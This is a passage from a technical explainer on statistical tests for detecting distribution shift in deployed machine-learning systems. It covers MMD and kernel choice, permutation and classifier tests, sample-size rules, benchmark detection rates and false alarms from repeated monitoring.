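MMD tests all the numbers in a representation together, so it can detect changes in how they relate to each other. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (2008) describes MMD as the largest difference that any function in a certain class of smooth functions can produce between its average over the reference sample and its average over the batch. The paper illustrates this with a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution that have the same mean and variance, so comparing means or variances would miss the difference between them. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and the maximising function is positive in those places and negative in between.

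The calculation does not require a search through functions, only a kernel k(x, y). The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ²)

which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for distant ones. Here γ is the width, or scale, of the kernel. Some papers put an extra factor of 2 in the denominator. With reference inputs x₁, …, xₙ and batch inputs x′₁, …, x′ₘ, the estimate of the squared MMD is

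[1/(n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − [2/(nm)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

The estimate is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If these averages are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.40, the estimate is 0.20. The first two averages leave out each input's similarity with itself, which is always 1 and would bias the estimate upward. The resulting unbiased estimate averages zero when nothing has changed, so it is often slightly negative.

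With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so given enough data, the test will detect any shift in the representation. But *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* also shows that no test can guarantee a given power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the shift. Suppose a faulty system stops passing on new mail and replays images drawn at random from an archive of a million genuine ones, none of them in the reference sample. The stream's distribution has changed completely, because every image now comes from a fixed list. Yet a batch of 100 contains no repeated image 99.5% of the time, and such a batch is statistically the same as a batch of new mail.

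### The width of the kernel

The kernel has a large effect on power, and Gretton, Sejdinovic and colleagues (2012) call the choice of kernel critical in *Optimal kernel choice for large-scale two-sample tests*. If the kernel's width is far too small, every input is similar only to itself, and if it is far too large, all inputs look alike. The *median rule* sets the width γ to the median distance between pairs of inputs in the pooled data. Ramdas and colleagues consider this a reasonable default because the true spread of the data is usually unknown.

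The rule works less well when the change is on a finer scale than the data as a whole. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) compared the rule with a method that picks the width with the highest estimated power. The two methods chose nearly the same width for large changes in the mean but different widths for changes in the variance, which supports the common view that the median can be too wide for the scale of the change.

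The problem is worse in Blob, a standard artificial example. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu et al., 2020) describes a version with nine equally common clusters. The shift leaves the centres of the clusters in place but stretches each cluster in its own direction. Eight out of nine pairs of points come from different clusters, so the median distance is a distance between clusters. With a kernel that wide, all pairs of points within a cluster have almost the same similarity. A narrower Gaussian kernel would help, but it would still need many samples because it treats all directions and clusters alike.

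### Permutation tests

The threshold for MMD depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so no general table exists. A *permutation test* estimates the threshold from the data themselves:

1. Compute the statistic T for the actual reference sample and batch.
2. Pool all n + m inputs, shuffle them, and label m of them "batch" and the rest "reference".
3. Compute the statistic again with these random labels.
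4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled values, for example 199.
5. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as T. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

This works because the pooled inputs are *exchangeable* when nothing has changed, meaning that reordering them doesn't alter their joint distribution. The actual division into reference and batch is then one more random division, so T is equally likely to take any rank among the 200 values. It lands in the top ten with a probability of 5%, and ties can only make an alarm less likely. The argument holds for any statistic and any sample size, so the same procedure can replace the rough formulas for the KS and chi-squared tests. Independent inputs from a single distribution are always exchangeable, but consecutive steps of one agent's run generally are not.

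Very small samples limit how low a permutation p-value can go. There are only 28 ways to choose two batch inputs from a pool of eight, so the p-value can't fall below 1/28, or 3.6%, even with a drastic shift. The number of shuffles imposes a similar limit. In an experiment in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, a mild artificial shift and a severe one both gave an MMD p-value of 0.016, because no shuffled value was as large as the real one in either case. So a permutation p-value can justify an alarm, but it doesn't measure the size of the shift.

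### Reducing the cost of MMD

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012), the standard reference on MMD, notes that the computation for MMD grows with the square of the sample size. A reference sample of 10,000 and a batch of 100 together contain about 51 million pairs. The program needs to compute each pair's similarity only once, because shuffling changes only the labels, but storing the full table in double precision takes about 800 megabytes. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues ran their kernel tests on at most 1,000 deployment inputs.

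*Random Fourier features* avoid the pairwise comparisons. If one draws a vector w whose entries are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 2/γ², the average of cos(w·(x − y)) over such draws is exactly the Gaussian kernel. Since cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, this cosine splits into parts that depend on x alone and on y alone. A program can therefore draw R vectors once and replace each input by 2R numbers:

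z(x) = (1/√R) · (cos w₁·x, sin w₁·x, …, cos w_R·x, sin w_R·x)

The squared distance between the average z of the reference sample and the average z of the batch approximates the squared MMD. With R = 500, the example requires about 5 million products w·x instead of 51 million similarities, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the sample size. This version includes each input's similarity with itself, but the resulting bias is the same for every shuffle, so it doesn't affect a permutation test. The approximation can't detect a shift that leaves all 1,000 averages unchanged, so it no longer guarantees that every shift is detectable.

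### The classifier two-sample test

If a domain classifier can distinguish batch inputs from reference inputs it wasn't trained on, the distributions differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this into a test. They label the reference inputs 0 and the batch inputs 1, shuffle them, and split them into a training set and a held-out set. They train a classifier on the first and measure its accuracy on the second. If the distributions are the same, the labels are arbitrary and each held-out prediction has a probability of one half of being correct. With 100 held-out inputs, 59 or more correct predictions justify an alarm at the 5% level.

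Lopez-Paz and Oquab assume samples of equal size. A monitor with 10,000 reference inputs and a batch of 100 has to balance the two classes in the held-out data, because otherwise a classifier that always predicts "reference" would be right 99% of the time.

The accuracy also has a direct interpretation. The *total variation distance* between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier labels "reference". On balanced data its accuracy is

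½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A))

If the accuracy is 0.5 + g, then P(A) − Q(A) = 2g. The total variation distance is the largest such difference over all events, so it is at least 2g, and exactly 2g if no classifier could do better. A poor classifier can therefore understate a shift, and accuracy near 50% does not prove that the distributions match.

This holds for the classifier's true accuracy, which the measured accuracy only estimates. With 95% confidence, the true value is no more than √(ln 20 / (2N)) below the measured one, where N is the number of held-out inputs. This margin is 0.9 percentage points for N = 20,000. For N = 100 it is 12 points, so by this rather cautious bound a measured accuracy of 60% would not guarantee any distance.

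In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared research papers from two subject categories, "Bayes" and "Deep", using 216 held-out documents. A small neural network classifier detected the difference in every trial and ordinary MMD in 91% of trials. A faster version of MMD, whose running time grows linearly with sample size, detected it in 26%. Unlike an MMD value alone, the classifier also gives operators typical examples of what has changed, which are the batch inputs it labels most confidently.

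### An application to road tests

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* uses the classifier test to check whether a new version of a self-driving system might look better only because it drove in easier traffic. A neural network reduces each recorded driving situation to 64 numbers. A classifier is then trained to distinguish situations from two weeks in the same region, or from two regions in the same week, all recorded with the same driving software.

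The classifier distinguished the weeks with 53.3% accuracy and the regions with 66.5%. By the argument above, the total variation distances are at least 0.07 and 0.33, apart from sampling error. For the regions, this means that the share of some group of driving situations differs by about 33 percentage points. With samples of this size, the p-value would have been tiny for the regions and possibly for the weeks too, so the accuracy is more informative.

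When the shift is moderate, the program also looks for the kinds of situation that caused it. It averages the classifier's output over groups of similar situations and marks the groups whose average clearly differs from one half. Between weeks, it found more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary road changes that slowed the test car. The researchers then reweighted the earlier data to match two later periods, and the estimated rate of uncomfortable driving came within 1% of the true rate in both.

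However, the marked groups depended heavily on the representation. With 10 numbers instead of 64, the program found scattered groups that hardly overlapped with the original ones, and with 128 it found none. The classifier's accuracy stayed between 54% and 56% throughout, so the alarm seems to depend less on the representation than the marked groups do.

### Learned kernels and the cost of splitting

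Liu and colleagues apply the idea of training to MMD. In place of a plain Gaussian kernel, they use

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] · q(x, y)

where φ is a neural network that extracts features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs. The small constant ε ensures that the kernel never ignores the original inputs entirely. On Blob, the network can learn a different similarity measure for each cluster.

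Training maximises MMD²/σ, where σ measures how much the MMD estimate varies under the shift. For large samples of equal size n, the power is approximately

Φ(√n · MMD²/σ − r/(√n · σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the threshold for n times the estimated squared MMD. The first term dominates as n grows, so the best kernel is roughly the one with the largest MMD²/σ. Maximising MMD alone would be a mistake, because multiplying the kernel by 100 makes MMD larger without improving the test.

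Liu and colleagues also show that the accuracy test is nearly a special case of MMD. If the kernel is ¼ when the classifier labels both inputs "reference" and 0 otherwise, the MMD equals the difference between the accuracy and one half. This kernel treats borderline and highly confident predictions alike, which makes the statistic noisier than necessary.

Both methods have to split the data, using one part for training and the other for the test. A kernel or classifier will find differences in the batch it was trained on even when nothing has changed, because it can fit chance patterns in that sample. Testing on the same inputs would push the false alarm rate far above the permitted level. Shuffling the labels could correct for this only if the program retrained the network for every shuffle.

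With a small batch, splitting is expensive. Suppose a batch of 100 faces 100 reference inputs, and a classifier separates them with a true accuracy of 60%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximate formula for the power at significance level α, with N held-out inputs and an accuracy of 0.5 + g, is

Φ((g√N − ½ Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / √(¼ − g²))

If the classifier were supplied ready-made, all 200 inputs could be used for testing, and the test's power at the 5% level would be 89%. If half of the inputs are used for training, the power drops to 64%. If the classifier then reaches only 55% accuracy because it had so little training data, the power is 26%.

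*Aggregated kernels* avoid the split. MMDAgg, by Schrab and colleagues (2023), computes MMD with a collection of kernel widths and raises an alarm if any result is sufficiently extreme. It uses permutations to set a common correction for the multiple tests, which is less strict than Bonferroni's because it accounts for how strongly the results depend on each other. A related test, MMD-FUSE, merges the values for the different widths into one statistic before comparing it with a threshold. Neither test can adapt to the data as freely as a neural network.

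### Learning from reference data alone

Operators usually have plenty of reference data but few recent inputs. *LOTTERY* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, ICML 2026) therefore trains only on reference data and keeps the whole batch of recent inputs for the test.

They divide the reference sample into three parts. From the first part, the program learns several scores for a single input:

- the distance from the centre of the reference data, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance)
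- the average distance to the nearest reference inputs
- the density of reference inputs nearby, relative to the density around its neighbours (the local outlier factor)
- the similarity to selected reference inputs, as measured by a kernel

The second part of the reference sample fixes the normal mean and standard deviation of each score, so that the program can put all scores on the same scale. For a batch y₁, …, yₘ, the statistic is

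T = Σ_f w_f · (average of the standardised score f over the batch)²

The weight w_f is high for a score that responds to small artificial disturbances of the reference data but varies little between random groups of undisturbed inputs. Dividing by variability alone would favour a useless constant score.

The permutation test uses the third part of the reference sample. The program pools it with the batch, draws random groups of m inputs, and computes T for each group. Because the scores and weights were fixed beforehand on other data, the pooled inputs are exchangeable if the distribution has not changed, and the false-alarm guarantee holds without retraining.

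Tian and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 clean photographs as the reference sample and batches of photographs that an attacker had altered slightly to mislead a classifier. All the tests used embeddings from that classifier. The researchers also used Blob data with 4,000 reference points. At a significance level of 5%, the power was:

| Test | Photographs, batch of 4 | Photographs, batch of 10 | Blob, batch of 20 | Blob, batch of 50 |
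|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with median width | 51.9% | 94.5% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| MMDAgg | 30.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| MMD-FUSE | 30.4% | 85.3% | 5.6% | 12.0% |
| Classifier test | 6.8% | 28.6% | 6.4% | 8.5% |
| Learned deep kernel | 20.6% | 56.1% | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| LOTTERY | 96.6% | 100% | 52.4% | 82.4% |

With only two photographs, LOTTERY still had a power of 81%. A second table in the paper gives its power with four photographs as 93.2% rather than 96.6% for the same setting, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. LOTTERY's lead over the other tests is far larger than this discrepancy.

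On the photographs, plain MMD with the median width beat the learned kernel, which had to use part of a tiny batch for training. On Blob, where the median width is unsuitable, plain MMD did no better than raising alarms at random. Tests that split the batch can still work well when it is tiny. On particle physics measurements, all three such tests in the comparison detected every shift with batches of only three.

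LOTTERY needs a large reference sample relative to the batch. For Blob batches of 50, its power was 8% with 100 reference points, below MMD-FUSE's 12%, but rose to 73% with 1,000. The photographs were also a favourable case, because the attacker had altered every image in the batch. In the flood of sevens at the sorting centre, each image is ordinary on its own. The three scores that measure how unusual an input is would change only if sevens score differently from other digits on average, so detection might depend entirely on the kernel similarities.

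## How many samples a detection needs

Suppose the classifier at the mail-sorting centre marks 5% of images as unreadable, and the operators know this figure precisely from a large reference sample. They want an alarm if the share rises, with a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%. They need a batch of about 150 images to detect a rise to 10%. Detecting a rise to 6%, which is a fifth as large, takes about 3,100 images, or about 21 times as many.

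### The inverse-square rule

Take a monitor that averages one number per input. The number has a standard deviation of σ, and a shift raises its mean by Δ. In a batch of m independent inputs, the average varies by chance with a standard deviation of σ/√m. For a false-alarm probability of 5%, the threshold has to lie 1.645 of these standard deviations above the old mean. For a power of 80%, the new mean has to lie another 0.842 above the threshold. The shift is therefore just large enough when Δ = (1.645 + 0.842) · σ/√m, which gives

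m ≈ 6.2 · (σ/Δ)²

The batch size needed to detect a shift grows with the inverse square of the shift's size. Detecting a shift of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 25 inputs, 0.1 standard deviations takes about 620, and 0.01 takes about 62,000.

For a share, each input counts as 0 or 1, and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). It changes along with the share, so the formula for a rise from p₀ to p₁ has two terms:

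m ≈ [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

This gives the 150 and 3,100 images in the example. The ratio is 21 rather than 25 because a share of 10% varies more than a share of 6%. For small batches, the formula slightly underestimates the number of images needed, because the alarm threshold must be a whole number. With a batch of 150, an alarm at 12 unreadable images has a false-alarm probability of 7.4%, which is too high. An alarm at 13 lowers it to 3.8%, but the power is then only 75%.

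Stricter error rates require fewer additional samples than greater sensitivity does. Lowering the false-alarm probability from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the required batch size by 2.5, whereas halving the smallest shift the monitor should detect multiplies it by four.

A limited reference sample also adds noise. With 10,000 reference images, detecting the rise from 5% to 6% takes a batch of about 4,400 instead of 3,100. With fewer than about 2,900 reference images, no batch is large enough, because the operators don't know the old share accurately enough to recognise a change of one percentage point.

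All these figures are for independent inputs. If 3,100 images come from 310 mailings of ten nearly identical letters each, they provide little more information than 310 independent images would.

### Dilution

Often a fault affects only some of the inputs, such as the mail that passes through one new scanner. If a fraction e of the inputs shifts by Δ, the average over the whole batch shifts by only eΔ. Substituting eΔ for Δ in the formula multiplies the batch size by 1/e². When the affected inputs shift by one standard deviation, the approximate requirements are:

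| Share of inputs affected | Batch size | Affected inputs in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 7 |
| 50% | 25 | 12 |
| 10% | 620 | 62 |
| 1% | 62,000 | 620 |

The last column shows that the rarer the affected inputs are, the more of them the monitor needs. This is because the unaffected inputs add noise.

The KS test and MMD also need about 1/e² times as many inputs to detect a diluted shift. Dilution multiplies the largest gap between the two cumulative curves by e, but the KS threshold falls only with the square root of the batch size. For MMD, dilution multiplies the squared statistic by e², while the chance variation of that squared statistic falls in proportion to 1/m.

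A fault takes fewer samples to detect if it gives inputs a feature that no normal input has, because one such input is enough. If 1% of inputs have the feature, a batch of 161 has an 80% chance of containing at least one. The required batch size grows with 1/e instead of 1/e², where e is the fraction of affected inputs. This favours detectors that score single inputs.

### Detection rates on simulated image shifts

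Real monitors test several numbers at once and don't know which of them will shift. Rabanser and colleagues measured how often such monitors succeed. They used MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The reference sample came from 10,000 validation images per collection, and the batches contained between 10 and 10,000 test images. The researchers simulated ten shifts:

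- random noise in the pixels, at three strengths
- rotation, displacement and zooming, at three strengths
- small alterations calculated to mislead a classifier
- removal of some or all images of one class (a "knock-out")
- a knock-out combined with medium rotation, displacement and zooming of half of the images
- a batch with images of only one class, some of them also rotated, displaced and zoomed

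They applied each shift to 10%, 50% and 100% of the relevant images and repeated everything on five random splits of the data. With two collections, this makes 30 runs per shift and batch size. The significance level was 5%. Averaged over all the shifts, the tests raised an alarm in the following share of runs:

| Representation and test | 10 images | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
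| Soft outputs, KS tests | 19% | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 3% | 15% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 27% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Hard predictions, chi-squared test | 3% | 7% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 3% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Even the best method missed about half of the shifts with 100 images and a fifth with 10,000. The domain classifier was almost useless with 10 or 20 images and still weak with 100. With 10 images, it had only five examples of the new data to train on. By 1,000 images, it outperformed the test on hard predictions. The researchers were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, given how strict the Bonferroni correction is.

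The averages hide a wide spread. For soft outputs with KS tests, the detection rates depended on the strength of the shift and the share of images affected as follows:

| | 10 images | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts | 0% | 0% | 14% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium shifts | 14% | 21% | 39% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large shifts | 32% | 54% | 78% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
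| 10% of images affected | 11% | 15% | 24% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% of images affected | 14% | 28% | 52% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% of images affected | 26% | 41% | 61% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

The tests detected large shifts 54% of the time with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect small shifts at the same rate. They hardly detected the weakest noise, raising alarms in 10% of runs even at the largest batch size.

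The threshold formula for the KS test explains the knock-out results quite well. Removing all, half or a tenth of one class in ten lowers its share from 10% to 0%, 5.3% or 9.1%. If the classifier is accurate, the cumulative curve for that class's probability moves by 0.10, 0.047 or 0.009. With ten tests and 10,000 reference images, the gap between the curves must exceed 0.124 for a batch of 200, 0.079 for 500 and 0.024 for 10,000. So no knock-out should be reliably detectable at 200 images, only the complete one at 500, and two of the three at 10,000. The measured detection rates at these batch sizes were 7%, 33% and 70%.

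The figures for 10% of images affected overstate how well the tests detect such small shifts. In two of the ten shifts, a large part of the change was always present and only an added change varied. For example, one batch contained images of only one class, even when just 10% of them were rotated. With 100 images, the tests detected these two shifts almost every time. If the average weights every shift equally, these two account for at least 18 of its 25 percentage points. The detection rate for the other eight would then be roughly 10% or less, not far above the false-alarm rate.

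Pullu and colleagues' rerun of the benchmark gives a more direct test of the dilution rule. They repeated three of the methods and got detection rates that differed from the originals by 3.0 to 5.3 percentage points on average. When they added noise to images and ran KS tests on the raw pixels, the median p-value dropped below 5% at 50 images if all were noisy, at 200 if half were, and at 10,000 if a tenth were. Starting from 50, the rule predicts 200 and 5,000, and 10,000 was the next batch size they tried above 5,000. The agreement may be partly luck, since the batch sizes were so far apart.

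In the rerun, shifts were also harder to detect in the photographs than in the handwritten digits. With 1,000 images, all three methods detected every shift that combined image changes with a knock-out or single-class batch on the digits, but only about 60% of these shifts on the photographs. Neither KS method detected any of the calculated alterations on the photographs, and MMD detected 7%.

The overall percentages are averages over one selection of shifts and would change with a different selection. They also predate newer tests such as LOTTERY, which need far fewer images in favourable cases. But the large difference between strong and weak shifts follows from the inverse-square rule, so it remains even with a better test.

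Tests on large batches also detect unintended differences. Rabanser and colleagues found that MNIST's test set differs from its training set, although people had assumed the split was random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### Millions of rows and a natural limit

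A large online service may have millions of inputs per batch, so chance variation is rarely its main problem. Pullu and colleagues divided the 137.5 million rows of their Trendyol table into 50 consecutive batches of about 2.75 million each. They dropped the 148 numerical columns that contained only zeros, kept the other ten, and added an artificial label. Each row describes a collection of products, and the label initially recorded whether the collection had any visual similarity to a given product, which was true of 22% of rows.

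Later in the stream, the researchers replaced some of these labels with the results of a second rule, which was based on the similarity of the texts and was true for 45% of rows. The columns stayed the same. The tests could still detect this concept shift because they used the labels as well as the columns.

The strong version of the shift changed about 26% of the labels in a fully shifted batch. On this version, MMD with random Fourier features raised an alarm for 80.4% of the shifted batches and 3.2% of the unshifted ones, averaged over four patterns of change. It detected 95% of the shifted batches after a sudden change and 71% when the change built up slowly. These figures are uncertain because each pattern had a single run with at most 21 shifted batches; the 95% confidence interval for the 71% figure is 50% to 86%. The *sliced Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far the values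 would have to move along random directions to turn one sample into the other, detected 82.7% of the shifted batches but also raised an alarm for about 10% of the unshifted ones.

Two other methods raised alarms whether or not the data had shifted. Exact MMD, run on subsamples of 3,000 rows, flagged 98.4% of unshifted batches, and the researchers could not establish why. The column-by-column KS test flagged every batch because of the identification-number columns. Two of these columns always produced a gap of about 0.20, while the shift produced a gap of only about 0.06 in the label column. The test compared 10,000 reference rows with 20,000 batch rows, which gives a threshold of only about 0.02, so it could probably have detected the strong shift if the researchers had removed those two columns.

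No test was reliable in the weak version, where only 0.29% to 0.57% of labels changed over the whole stream and about 1.4% changed in a fully shifted batch. MMD with random Fourier features detected none of the shifted batches, and the sliced Wasserstein distance detected 10% to 17% of them, hardly more than its false-alarm rate.

A shortage of rows does not explain this failure. In a fully shifted batch, the weak version raises the share of positive labels from about 22.0% to 22.5%. A test on that share alone needs about 33,000 rows by the inverse-square rule, if the old share is known exactly. The researchers had 2.75 million rows per batch and 100,000 reference rows, so the change is about four times as large as the chance variation in random samples.

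But the batches also differed from each other naturally. One unshifted batch had 19.1% positive labels, a difference five times as large as the weak shift. The researchers set the MMD threshold using 29 unshifted batches, and this one largely determined its value, a squared MMD of 0.003. They kept the batch because it was a real feature of the data.

The weak shift was too small to reach the threshold of 0.003 on its own. It mixed the second labelling rule into the data with a weight of 2.5%, compared with 45% for the strong shift. The squared MMD is proportional to the square of this weight, so the weak shift's contribution was 324 times smaller. To reach the threshold, the squared MMD between the two rules' distributions would have to be 4.8, but its maximum is 2 for a Gaussian kernel of the usual scale. More rows per batch would not have helped, because the threshold reflects natural differences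 between batches, which don't shrink as batches grow.

Pullu and colleagues suggest testing intermediate strengths with repeated runs, and they do not present the weak result as a fundamental limit. A threshold set without the unusual batch would be lower, but it would trigger an alarm whenever a similar batch arrived. Operators with very large batches therefore have to find out how much their normal batches differ before they can say which shifts they can detect.

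### Shifts of unknown form

The inverse-square rule describes only how the batch size grows for a particular shift. To guard against every shift of a given size, operators need at least the *minimax* sample size, which is the smallest sample with which some test can meet its target error rates even for the shift in a stated class that is hardest to detect.

The class has to exclude arbitrarily fine-grained shifts, since no sample size would suffice for those. The usual restriction is on smoothness, s, which is roughly the number of times one can differentiate the probability density before it becomes too irregular. Let d be the number of dimensions and r the size of the shift, measured as twice the total variation distance. In a paper mainly about tests that protect personal data, Kim (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Rates for Smooth Two-Sample Testing under Central Differential Privacy*, also states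 the requirement without privacy:

N ≈ C · (1/r)^(2 + d/(2s))

Here N is the size of the smaller sample, which in monitoring is usually the batch. The constant C depends on d, s and the permitted error rates. Its value is not given, so the formula shows how fast the required sample size grows but can't be used to calculate it.

A chi-squared test shows the trade-off that produces the exponent. Divide each dimension into κ intervals, which gives k = κᵈ cells, and count the inputs in each cell. Changes within a cell don't affect the counts, and for densities of smoothness s, the part of the shift hidden this way can be as large as about κ⁻ˢ. To keep it below r, κ has to be about (1/r)^(1/s), so k is about (1/r)^(d/s). If the cells are about equally common, a shift of size r raises the chi-squared statistic by about N · r², while the statistic's chance variation grows with √k. The test can therefore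 detect the shift when N is about √k/r², and substituting for k gives the formula. Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016) proved in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality* that a chi-squared test with the right cell size attains the best possible rate, using a slightly different measure of the shift's size.

For a known shift, halving its size multiplies the sample size by 4. For unknown shifts, the formula gives these factors:

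| Dimensions | Factor if s = 1 | Factor if s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 128 | 9.5 |
| 32 | 262,144 | 64 |

With a representation of 32 numbers and little smoothness, a monitor that can barely detect every shift of a certain size would need 262,144 times as much data to detect every shift half as large. No operator could collect that much, so protecting against all fine-grained shifts is impossible in practice, even after reducing thousands of pixels to 32 numbers.

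This seems to contradict results showing that tests for any kind of shift, such as MMD, need a sample that grows only with the inverse square of the effect. Arias-Castro and colleagues explain that those results fix the pattern of the change and let only its strength shrink. The new density is g = f + εh, where f is the old density, h is the fixed pattern and ε is the strength. Dilution is a change of this kind, because the affected inputs keep the same distribution and just become rarer. The inverse-square rule is correct for each fixed pattern, but its constant depends on the pattern and can be very large when h alternates between many small regions. Arias-Castro and colleagues find it hard to justify fixing the pattern when both distributions are unknown, and they add that doing so hides the effect of dimension.

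Which view is more useful for monitoring depends on the faults operators expect. A new scanner or a sudden excess of sevens changes large regions of the representation in the same direction, and a modest batch can reveal it. The minimax formula describes the worst case, which may be rare in practice. But good detection rates on coarse shifts, such as the rotations and noise in the image benchmark, are no evidence that a monitor would notice a fine-grained shift.

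As with kernel tests, detection is easier when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that a suitably tuned chi-squared test then attains the rate for the dimension of the surface. Not knowing the smoothness in advance makes detection only slightly harder. In *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026) combine tests at several scales, and this reduces the effective sample size by a factor of only √(log log n), which is about 1.6 for a million inputs. They also note that permutation tests and kernel tests already attain the best rate, so a better general-purpose test can improve only the constant.

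A larger reference sample helps less than one might hope. In Kim's setting, the smaller sample determines the rate, so a long archive cannot make up for a short batch. For data in k categories with no restriction on how common each one is, an archive does help up to a point. Bhattacharya and Valiant (2015), in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, determined the best possible trade-off. Leaving out constants, a reference sample of size n needs a batch of

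m ≈ max(k/(√n · r²), √k/r²)

provided that n is at least k^(2/3)/r^(4/3). With 10,000 categories and r = 1, enlarging the reference sample from about 460 to 10,000 cuts the batch from about 460 to 100. Beyond that, more reference data do not reduce the batch further.

These sample sizes are for distinguishing a shift of size r from no shift. Real streams are never exactly unchanged, so operators may prefer a test that ignores small differences and flags only large ones. For a fixed r, the sample size for such a test grows with k/log k instead of k^(2/3), according to *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2013). For a million categories, again ignoring constants, that is about 72,000 inputs instead of 10,000.

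## False alarms and delay when a stream is tested repeatedly

A test with a significance level of 5% raises a false alarm on average in one unchanged batch out of 20. That may be acceptable for a single decision, such as whether to accept a new data source. But a monitor repeats the test on every new batch for as long as the system runs, so false alarms are inevitable, and the operators can only choose how often they occur.

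### How false alarms accumulate

If the batches are independent and each is tested at a significance level of 5%, the first false alarm comes after 1/0.05 = 20 batches on average. The probability of at least one false alarm in 100 batches is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A mail-sorting centre that tests one batch an hour would get about 440 false alarms a year. To average one a year, it would need a significance level of about 0.011%. Keeping 80% power at that level takes batches 3.3 times as large as at 5%, according to the formula for a monitor that averages one number per input.

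In practice the tests are not quite independent, because they all use the same reference sample. If that sample contains unusually few sevens, every ordinary batch seems to contain too many. The 5% false alarm rate is an average over possible reference samples, so one centre might get false alarms in 2% of its batches and another in 10%.

The Bonferroni correction works for a number of tests fixed in advance, but a monitor with no end date would need a significance level of zero for each test. Operators can instead split a total significance level of 5% across the tests, giving later tests ever smaller shares. This keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 5%, but the monitor becomes less sensitive over time. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) note in *E-detectors* that the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change occurs. Most methods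 for long streams therefore allow for eventual false alarms and limit their frequency.

### A simulation of 30 days of monitoring

In the preprint *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated a month of daily tests on Adult Income, a public table of census records with about 30,000 rows and 14 columns. Each day, the program compared a random batch from the table with fixed reference data. Singh tried batches of 50 to 500 rows and ran every setting five times.

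Three of the five detectors were tests at a level of 5%: KS, MMD and *least-squares density difference* (LSDD), which directly estimates the difference between two probability densities. The fourth was a domain classifier that raised an alarm at an AUROC of 0.6 or more. The fifth was the *population stability index* (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. It sorts the values of a column into bins, here ten, and computes

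PSI = Σ (bᵢ − rᵢ) · ln(bᵢ/rᵢ)

where rᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of the reference sample and the batch in bin i. By industry convention, a PSI above 0.2 triggers an alarm. Nothing changed during the 30 days, so every alarm was false. The average number of days with an alarm was:

| Detector | 50 rows | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
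| Domain classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

PSI did badly on small batches because its threshold doesn't depend on batch size. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/m for a batch of m rows. For 50 rows that is 0.18, just below the threshold of 0.2, and a single column exceeds the threshold about 35% of the time. If any one of 14 columns can trigger an alarm, there will be an alarm almost every day. At 150 rows, this approximation predicts almost no alarms, but Singh found alarms on 12 days. Rare categories that leave some bins empty may explain the difference.

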